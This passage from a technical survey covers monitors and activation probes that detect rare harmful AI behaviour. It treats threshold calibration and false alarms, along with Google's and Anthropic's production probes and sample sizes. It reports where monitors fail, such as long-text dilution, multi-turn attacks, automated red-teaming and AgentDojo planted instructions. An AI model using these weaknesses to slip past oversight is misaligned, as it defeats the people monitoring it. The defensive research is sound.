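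### False alarms over a whole task

A low FPR per step can add up to a high FPR per task, as the earlier example of a 200-step task showed. If the FPR per step is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| FPR per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
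| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These figures change when errors cluster, for example because an agent that tests software for security flaws reads suspicious code at every step. The rate per task is lowest when each harmless task sets off an alarm at every step or at none, which makes it equal to the rate per step. It is highest, at $np$, when no harmless task has more than one false alarm. The rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. With an FPR of 5% per step and ten steps, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

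The developer can avoid estimating the dependence between steps by recording the highest score in each harmless task and setting the threshold from those maxima. The steps within a task can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the tasks are independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds this way for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail.

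Another option is to divide the allowed false alarm rate equally among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this with using the maximum, for models that generate images in a series of steps. Under the average rule, dividing the rate over $T$ steps takes at least $T/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, but using the maximum takes only $1/\alpha - 1$. For tasks of 100 steps and a target of 1% per task, these minimums are 9,999 and 99 tasks. Dividing the rate also makes the threshold stricter than necessary when errors cluster.

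The developer has to count calibration cases in the units that can raise an alarm, such as whole tasks. A hundred harmless tasks of 200 steps each contain 20,000 scores but only 100 independent cases. A hundred cases are enough to certify an FPR of 5% per task with 95% confidence, but not 1%. Similarly, 3,000 conversations from ten users may contain much less information than 3,000 from different users.

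### An audit of four alarm policies

A correctly calculated threshold can still fail in use if harmful cases score below it or if live traffic differs from the calibration set. Adding calibration cases from the same source solves neither problem. Gao's October 2026 audit found examples of both, as well as a test with too few calibration cases to set any threshold.

The audit covers four prediction tasks. In the first, the monitor recognises high-stakes requests in the data from McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. On AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out. On ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail its task. For each task, Gao compared a text-based monitor, an activation probe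 and a combination of the two. The thresholds were meant to keep the FPR below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the combined monitors.

| Test | Calibration cases | AUROC | FPR and TPR, 5% setting | FPR and TPR, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
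| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The small calibration set probably explains part of the low TPR on high-stakes requests. With 69 cases, only the highest score could be the threshold at the 5% setting, and the measured FPR was far below 5%. Refusal prediction had more calibration cases, so its main problem at the 5% setting was poor separation in the tail. Even with an ordinary 5% threshold, without the 95% guarantee, the activation probe would have caught only 75% of refusals. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but excluding them barely changed the result.

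Activations still helped in both tests. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitors caught 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals, and adding activations raised these rates by 26 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

On AgentDojo, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt scored above the threshold, and a detection if any harmful attempt did. A case with both kinds of attempt could count as both a false alarm and a detection. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt, and at the 10% setting it caught four. The AUROC is measured over single attempts and the detection rate over cases, so they are not directly comparable. A result of 0 out of 38 is also compatible with a true detection rate of up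 to about 9%.

The three main AgentDojo monitors raised too many false alarms at the 10% setting, with rates from 18.7% to 20.0%. The activation probe raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, so the two sets probably differed. The text-based monitor also raised too many, which suggests that activations were not the cause. False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

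ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold or the 59 needed for a 5% threshold. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

None of the monitors in the main analysis reached a TPR of 80%, Gao's chosen minimum. In an additional experiment, Gao trained the refusal probe specifically for low false positive rates. At the 10% setting, its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.934 to 0.918. Gao ran this experiment after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

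The audit has one author, and its agent tests are small. They used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo had fewer harmful cases than Gao's minimum of 40. The results also depend on using ten attempts per case. When Gao recalculated the thresholds for single attempts, the combined monitor's TPR at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used. The AgentDojo rates are therefore a poor guide to monitoring an agent that tries each task once. Four hand-picked tests are also not enough to establish how often activation monitors fail in general.

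### Conformal risk control

Methods that set thresholds by ranking a new case among calibration cases are called conformal methods. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended them to limit the average of any loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, such as the share of harmful cases missed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply this to monitors that score a language model's output as the model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as any step crosses the threshold, so the alarm unit is the whole output. If a threshold flags $k$ of $n$ safe calibration outputs, it is acceptable when

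$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The developer uses the least strict threshold that meets this condition. For false alarms, this is the average rule applied to whole outputs. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that meets the target with a chosen level of confidence.

Both versions kept false alarms within their targets in tests on mathematical errors and harmful conversations. How many harmful outputs they caught depended on the quality of the scores. They caught nearly all of them on one dataset, using a classifier trained for it, but fewer than 80% on another, using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. For mathematical errors, replacing the external classifier with the model's own token probabilities reduced the detection rate from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%. That comparison used false alarm targets of 5% to 50%, far above what a developer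 could accept for rare behaviour.

Schirmer and colleagues compared their method with one from Sadhuka and colleagues. After each step, the latter estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. In theory, one version of this method can control false alarms without a calibrated threshold, but only if the developer knows how scores are distributed for right and wrong outputs. Schirmer and colleagues had to estimate these distributions, and on one model this version's false alarm rate exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%.

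Conformal calibration may add little for a probe, because a probe's scores are nearly continuous. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how likely emails were to be phishing, and it used only 11 different values. With a target FPR of 1%, a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data gave an FPR of 4.0%. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but lowered the TPR from 94% to 88%. For a small fine-tuned classifier with over 1,000 distinct scores, both methods met the target, with FPRs of 0.8% and 0.6%. For a probe, the choice between these methods may therefore matter less than the choice of calibration cases.

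Conformal risk control can also limit the share of harmful cases a monitor misses, though the monitor then raises more false alarms. This requires labelled harmful cases that resemble future ones, and developers rarely have such cases for deception or sabotage.

### What the guarantees assume about future traffic

All these guarantees require calibration cases and future harmless cases to be exchangeable, meaning that if their scores were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which came from live traffic. The guarantees that come with a confidence level also require the cases to be independent.

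In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when calibration data differ from live traffic. They set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors, including a linear probe, to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the probe's FPR was between 12.4% and 19.8%, depending on the language model. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, but the researchers estimated that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above 9%.

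Setting new thresholds on prompts from real users lowered the probe's FPR to about 3% to 5%, but its average TPR across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. At a target FPR of 1%, the average TPR was 19–42%, even though the average AUROCs were 0.88–0.95. The probe almost stopped detecting some attacks. On one model, it had an AUROC of 0.968 for an attack that adds a specially chosen string to a request, but it caught 47% of these prompts at a target FPR of 5% and none at 1%.

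A small change in traffic matters most when the target FPR is low. Bista and colleagues note that if calibration and live traffic differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, a target FPR of $\alpha$ can become as high as $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations shift to a new topic that the probe always flags. An FPR of 5% would rise to about 6%, but an FPR of 0.1% would rise to about 1.1%, producing 11 times as many false alarms.

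If the developer knows how the traffic has changed, they can give more weight to the kinds of cases that are more common in live traffic than in the calibration set. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends reweighting for mild shifts and collecting new calibration data after an update to the agent. Reweighting cannot help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set.

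Acting on a monitor's scores can also change the inputs it scores later. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot controller that replans more often when its uncertainty score is high. The researchers set a threshold that 10% of scores should exceed. In ordinary runs, 15.6% of scores exceeded it, but when the controller acted on the scores, 33.3% did, because it measured its uncertainty more often in difficult situations. Something similar could happen if an AI agent retries a task after each alarm, or if users rephrase blocked requests. A developer who calibrates a probe while it only records scores should therefore recheck its FPR once it starts blocking or interrupting.

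Attackers who only disguise harmful requests do not affect the FPR guarantee, because it concerns harmless traffic, but they can still lower the TPR. When the harmful behaviour is rare, the developer can notice many changes in the FPR without labels, because nearly all flags are false alarms. If the share of traffic that the probe flags doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the FPR has probably doubled. The developer can then set a new threshold using a recent random sample of traffic. A fall in the TPR is much harder to notice, because missed cases produce no flags and correct flags are a very small share of all flags.

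## Reducing a probe's errors through training, pooling and a second review

Raising a threshold lowers the false positive rate (FPR) but causes more misses. To reduce both, a developer has to separate the scores of harmful and harmless texts better, by changing what the probe learns from or how it combines the tokens of a text. The developer can also have a second detector recheck some of the probe's decisions.

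### Training on a few harmful examples

A developer looking for rare behaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a handful of harmful ones. The developer can keep all the harmless examples or discard most of them so that the two classes are the same size. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark from those of Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested the email probes on spam text messages, a format absent from the training data. The table shows how results changed, averaged over the five best kinds of probe, when training included the extra harmless examples.

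| Test | Harmless training examples | AUROC, 1–10 harmful examples | TPR at 1% FPR, 1–10 harmful examples | TPR at 1% FPR, 50–150 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1,750 | +0.045 | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 340 | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1,750 | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

Extra harmless examples probably help because they show how much ordinary texts vary. Many directions in activation space will separate five spam emails from five ordinary ones by chance, but few of those will also separate the same five from 1,750 ordinary ones. The linear probes used a weighted loss, in which each of five spam emails would count 350 times as much as an ordinary email. Without the weights, a probe could get a low loss by classifying everything as harmless.

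The benefit did not carry over to text messages, where the TPR fell. The email probes may have learned what ordinary emails look like, which would help little with text messages. A developer whose harmless examples come from last year's traffic could have the same problem.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many generated emails made results worse on average, apparently because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, but Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that a model may struggle to write varied examples of misbehaviour at the edge of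 its own abilities.

A developer can also make the activations more informative by giving the model a prompt about the classification task before reading them. Tillman and Mossing found that this made their probes more accurate, and they expected it to help most where labelled examples are scarce. However, the model has to process the extra prompt, so the probe saves less computation.

McKenzie and colleagues instead began by training their probes on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o. The probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could cause significant harm. Adding 32 examples of the kind used in the test raised the mean AUROC, and with more of these examples the probes outperformed the best language model the team had prompted for the same task. The synthetic data still helped when 256 such examples were available.

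Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and even 16 are hard to find when the behaviour is rare. In the million-conversation example, reviewers confirm eight harmful conversations among about 1,000 flagged ones. To collect 16, they would have to read about 2,000 flagged conversations out of two million, and all 16 would be ones the probe already catches.

### Pooling over long texts

How a probe combines its token values matters more as texts get longer. Suppose a probe gives each ordinary token a value of −2 and each of the 50 tokens in a harmful passage a value of 4. It flags a text if the pooled value is above 0. The table shows the results of four pooling methods. The text in the last row has no harmful passage, but one stray token has a value of 8.

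| Text | Mean | Attention | Highest 10-token average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 50 harmful | 1.00 | 3.96 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens, 50 harmful | −1.97 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 tokens, 50 harmful | −2.00 | −1.96 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens, one stray token | −2.00 | −1.85 | −1 | 8 |

Averaging the token scores catches the harmful passage only if the passage makes up more than a third of the text. Taking the maximum score catches it at any length, but also flags the harmless text because of one token. Any additional token could cause such a false alarm, so the risk grows with the length of the text, just as it grows with the number of steps in an agent's task.

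Attention pooling is a weighted mean that learns which tokens to emphasise. It has one vector $q$ that sets each token's weight and another vector $v$ that sets its value:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}\; v^\top x_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top x_j}}$$

The table assumes that each suspicious token gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. This is enough to make the passage detectable in a text of 10,000 tokens, but in a text of a million tokens the ordinary ones again outweigh it.

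Rolling-window pooling averages the probe's values over each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This dilutes a single stray high value with nine ordinary ones, but a harmful passage that fills several windows completely still produces high averages. Longer texts still contain more windows that could cause a false alarm, but each window is less likely to cause one than a single token would be.

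MultiMax pooling, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, returns to the maximum but uses several value vectors, called heads. Each head picks out its own highest token, and the probe adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_h^\top x_j$$

A harmful text can thus score highly because one token looks like a request for code and another names a target. The probe Google selected for most of its experiments computes an attention-weighted average within each rolling window of ten tokens and takes the maximum. Google's attention, window and MultiMax probes all pass the activations through a small neural network first.

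The best pooling method depends on what the probe is meant to detect. For judging the stakes of a conversation, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, the mean, and a mean weighted by the tokens' own values. The maximum and the rolling window did worse on most of their data, and a probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly. A conversation's stakes often depend on the whole text, so there may be no single passage to find. The texts were also short, about 300 tokens on average, so dilution from averaging was less of a problem.

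### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

A monitor that can stop an answer midway has to score it token by token, but developers usually label only the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same words and one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, even though that part is harmless in both.

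To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's values over the last 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with an average of −2. Scoring the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless therefore adds very little to the loss, but a confident false alarm at any position in a harmless exchange dominates it.

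The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. At the thresholds used, 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations were refused. Both changes together let fewer attacks through than either one alone. A probe that read all layers of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than a separate language-model classifier did.

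*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe designed to reduce such false alarms, which often come from technical terms that biologists and chemists use daily. Cunningham and colleagues had already trained on many harmless scientific exchanges, so He, Sel and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the pooling, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows in an exchange. For harmless training examples, they also add a penalty when the values of suspicious-looking windows vary widely, which discourages isolated peaks. They leave this penalty out for harmful examples, because a harmful request and its later elaboration may be far apart.

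Averaging alone may reduce the effect of a single high-scoring token less than it appears to. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one token with a very high score raises all 16 windows that contain it, and the eight highest windows can all come from the same 23 tokens. The penalty on harmless examples may therefore be important for suppressing the effect of single terms.

On biological requests, the new method raised the AUROC from 97.4% to about 98.2% and the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 36% relative to the earlier streaming method. Gains were smaller elsewhere, where the researchers measured them with a version of AUROC that puts the FPR on a logarithmic scale and so gives more weight to strict thresholds. Compared with the method from Cunningham and colleagues, the gain was 1.6 to 7.9 points on chemical requests and 0.3 to 1.1 points on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues. The new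 probe also scored up to 1.4 points below the best alternative on the high-stakes data. The high-stakes texts are about a tenth as long as the biological and chemical exchanges, so they contain less sustained evidence to average. He and colleagues also think the looser definition of "high-stakes" makes the task harder for their method.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes work when a deployed system's traffic changes. Their probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples included 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, but no long prompts. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens, and training on such texts increased the cost 22-fold.

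To set thresholds, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates on different kinds of data:

$$\text{overall error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i E_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. If 1 in 100,000 prompts were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic, because 1% of ordinary traffic would contain about 100,000 times as many prompts as 1% of attacks.

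For each design, they trained 100 probes with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. The table gives results on separate test data.

| Detector | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
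| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Selected probe (attention in rolling windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

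The mean probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but missed almost all of those in long ones. Attention pooling was only slightly better on long prompts. It raised no false alarms on them and missed most attacks, as expected from dilution, although the paper describes attention as prone to false alarms on long texts.

Methods that rely on a few tokens had the reverse problem and flagged too many long ordinary prompts. The linear probe with a moving average gives the latest token half the weight, so it behaves much like a maximum. It missed few attacks in long prompts, but its FPR rose from 1% on short ordinary prompts to nearly 14% on long ones. One MultiMax design with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe avoided both problems without any long training examples.

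The probe did much worse on attacks spread over several turns, missing 26%. The 41 training examples may have been too few. A lower threshold might catch more attacks, but harmless conversations about security can look similar, and the probe already flagged 11% of those. The moving-average probe missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

Attempts to evade detection also caused errors. The selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts in an existing collection of jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it missed 42% of those that Google generated by automated red-teaming, compared with 21% for Flash. Probes and language models can thus have different weaknesses, and neither is reliably more robust.

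The weights strongly affect the results. In an earlier analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The selected design had an FPR of 0.2% on short ordinary prompts but missed 10% of long attacks and 39% of multi-turn ones.

The selected probe had an overall test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs over 10,000 times as much to run. These totals appear to use a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error rates for each dataset give totals of about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Gemini.

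The comparison between designs is also uncertain. When Kramár and colleagues resampled the training seeds, the selected probe beat the linear probes every time, but it beat a design from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, only 51% of the time. This resampling measures variation between training seeds but not the error from using a limited number of test prompts. The selected probe's FPR of 1.2% on long prompts comes from about 10 false alarms in 812 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 2.3%.

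A probe's design affected its error more than the random seed used in training. For a typical seed, switching from the mean linear probe to the best design cut the overall error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 seeds usually cut it by only about 0.3 percentage points. The new pooling methods matter less if live traffic resembles the training data. On public datasets where the test data resembled the training data, ordinary attention pooling performed as well as any other design.

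### Sending every flag to a second detector

Suppose the probe in the million-conversation example sends every flagged conversation to a second detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the system raises an alarm only if both detectors flag the conversation. If their errors are independent among harmful conversations and among harmless ones, the rates multiply:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = 0.80 \times 0.90 = 72\%, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.001\%$$

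False alarms fall from about 1,000 to 10, while the expected number of harmful conversations caught falls from 8 to 7.2. Precision rises from 0.8% to 42%, even though the second detector has a higher FPR than the probe. The second detector processes only about 1,000 conversations.

The gain shrinks quickly if both detectors raise false alarms on the same conversations. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be their false positive rates and $\rho$ the correlation between their flags on harmless conversations. The combined rate is then

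$$\mathrm{FPR} = f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

If the two detectors' false positives have a correlation of only 0.1, the combined FPR rises from 0.001% to about 0.032%. The system would raise about 320 false alarms per million conversations, and its precision would be about 2%. At this correlation, the second detector flags about a third of the harmless conversations that the probe sends it, compared with 1% of harmless conversations in general. This could easily happen if both detectors respond to crime fiction.

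Agreement on harmful conversations has the opposite effect. If both detectors tend to catch the same obvious cases, the second one discards fewer of the probe's correct flags, and the combined TPR can reach 80%. It cannot be higher because the second detector reviews only the conversations that the probe flags.

For this reason, the first detector should have a loose threshold. Under the normal model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 22% of harmful conversations if it flags 0.1% of harmless ones, but 77% if it flags 5.5%. The second detector would then read only 55,000 conversations per million. McKenzie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their probe. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so they judged both too weak to justify acting on users directly. The probe caught far more at a false positive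 rate of 20% to 40%, which could make it useful as a first filter.

A probe and a text classifier seem to work better together than two text classifiers. On red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the rank correlation between scores was lower for the probe and a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 than for two such classifiers of different sizes. Fewer attacks also succeeded when they averaged the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's than when they averaged the two classifiers' scores. They chose the weights for each average on the test data, which probably makes the results slightly optimistic, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. In Gao's re-test at fixed thresholds, activations also improved a text-based monitor.

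These correlations come from attempted attacks, so they do not measure how often a probe and a classifier raise the same false alarms on ordinary traffic. That overlap largely determines the precision of a two-stage system when attacks are rare.

### Deferring only the uncertain cases

A system can instead accept the first detector's confident decisions, whether to pass or to flag, and send the rest for a second review. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answer is final.

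Overall error was lowest when the probe deferred about 8% of inputs to Flash, according to the main results, or about 3%, according to an appendix. The probe and Flash together had a lower error than either alone, and even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash did better than Flash. The probe also worked better with Flash than with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most of the error bars overlapped, and the researchers plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the advantage may be partly due to chance.

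This arrangement can improve the TPR as well as the FPR, because Flash can flag cases that the probe alone would have passed. But no one reviews the probe's most confident flags. If 0.05% of harmless conversations score above the upper threshold, they will produce 500 false alarms per million, however accurate the second detector is. A developer looking for behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000 would therefore do better to send all high-scoring conversations to the second detector and let the probe alone decide only which conversations to pass.

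McKenzie and colleagues also deferred uncertain cases, but chose them differently. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent the ones closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For most of the language models they tried, this gave a higher AUROC than either method alone. Even a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model that performed worse than the probe improved the result. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, deferring 40% of conversations worked as well as running the language model on all of them. With the strongest model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, adding the probe saved compute but did not improve performance.

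In a post about the work, McKenzie and colleagues explain that the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe as long as most fall in the uncertain region. The median score was a sensible place to look for uncertain cases on their test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes, but on live traffic with very few harmful conversations, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one. Deferring the middle 10% would send the language model 100,000 ordinary conversations per million and none of the highest-scoring ones. When the behaviour is rare, the developer has to defer conversations that score near the decision threshold instead, as Google did.

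GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers removed those it marked as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. This also made the test sets easier than live traffic, where such conversations are likely to be difficult for both detectors. In handwritten tests, the probe rated a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. A language model might correct such errors, but only if the system defers those conversations to it.

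### Figures from production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report how a two-stage system behaved on real traffic. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%), so the probe also influences the second decision.

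Anthropic ran this system on production traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, which recorded what the system would have done without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

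Some of the refusals may have been correct, so the refusal rate only approximates the FPR. The paper does not report how common harmful queries were, but if 1 in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10 of the 500 refusals could be correct, and precision would be at most 2%.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
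|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The clearest benefit of the probe is that it reduces computation. The system with the probe needed about an eighth as much as the one with two classifiers, but it refused somewhat more queries. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries with the probe, compared with five in 569,000. This lower rate is only weak evidence of better detection, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

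Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on that system, gives 0.38% as the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Most of the improvement since then probably did not come from probes, because a system with the older design and no probe refused only 0.073% in the newer tests.

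Neither Google's paper nor Anthropic's reports a TPR for real traffic. The red-team results show how well a system resists people trying to defeat it, but their requests may differ from harmful requests in ordinary use. To measure the TPR directly, a developer would have to find harmful conversations that the system let through, and random samples of unflagged traffic seldom contain any when the behaviour is rare.

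## How much traffic it takes to find or compare rare behaviour

With a few hundred thousand conversations, a developer who reviews every flag can usually find a behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000. Showing that the behaviour has doubled takes millions of conversations, and hundreds of millions if nobody reviews the flags.

### Finding one case

If a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent conversations include no harmful one is $(1-\pi)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/\pi$. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one harmful case. Conversely, if reviewers find no harmful case in $n$ conversations, the 95% upper limit on the prevalence is about $3/n$, a result called the rule of three. For example, if they find none in 10,000 conversations, the upper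 limit is about 300 harmful conversations per million.

This assumes that reviewers read every conversation and recognise every case. If they read only the conversations flagged by the probe from the million-conversation example, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, the developer needs 1.25 times as much traffic to make up for the cases the probe misses.

| Prevalence | Conversations, perfect detector | Conversations, TPR 80% | False flags to read |
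|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 38 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 375,000 | 375 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.75 million | 3,750 |

If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, reviewers read about 375 flags instead of 300,000 conversations. At five minutes per flag, this takes about 31 hours. If they stop at the first real case, they read 126 flags on average.

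If reviewers check every flag from $n$ conversations and confirm none, the upper limit on the prevalence is $3/(n \times \mathrm{TPR})$, or 3.75 per million after a million conversations at a TPR of 80%. The TPR must be the one for the behaviour being measured. A probe might catch 80% of the instructed lies in its test set but only 20% of spontaneous ones, in which case the limit for spontaneous lies is 15 per million. If it catches no spontaneous lies, the absence of confirmed cases puts no limit on their prevalence.

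The conversations also have to be independent. If all the harm comes from 1 user in 100,000, the developer needs traffic from about 300,000 users, however many conversations each of them has.

A developer with plenty of traffic can save reading time by raising the threshold and scanning more conversations. Under the normal model, raising the threshold until the FPR is 0.001% lowers this probe's TPR from 80% to 37%. The developer then needs about 810,000 conversations, but reviewers read only about eight false flags. The saving may be smaller if the scores are not normally distributed. A strict threshold also finds only the highest-scoring cases, which may all be of one kind.

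### Comparing two groups

Now suppose the developer wants to know whether a behaviour is more common with a new model than with an old one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which the developer counts cases in the two groups, the standard formula for the number of conversations per group is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Their sum squared is about 7.85. For a perfect detector and a behaviour that doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000,

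$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.00003}{0.00001^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ million}$$

Samples of this size would contain about 24 and 47 harmful conversations. The formula is approximate, and an exact test for such small counts would need slightly more traffic. The table applies the same formula to the probe's flags, with and without review, and also compares average scores.

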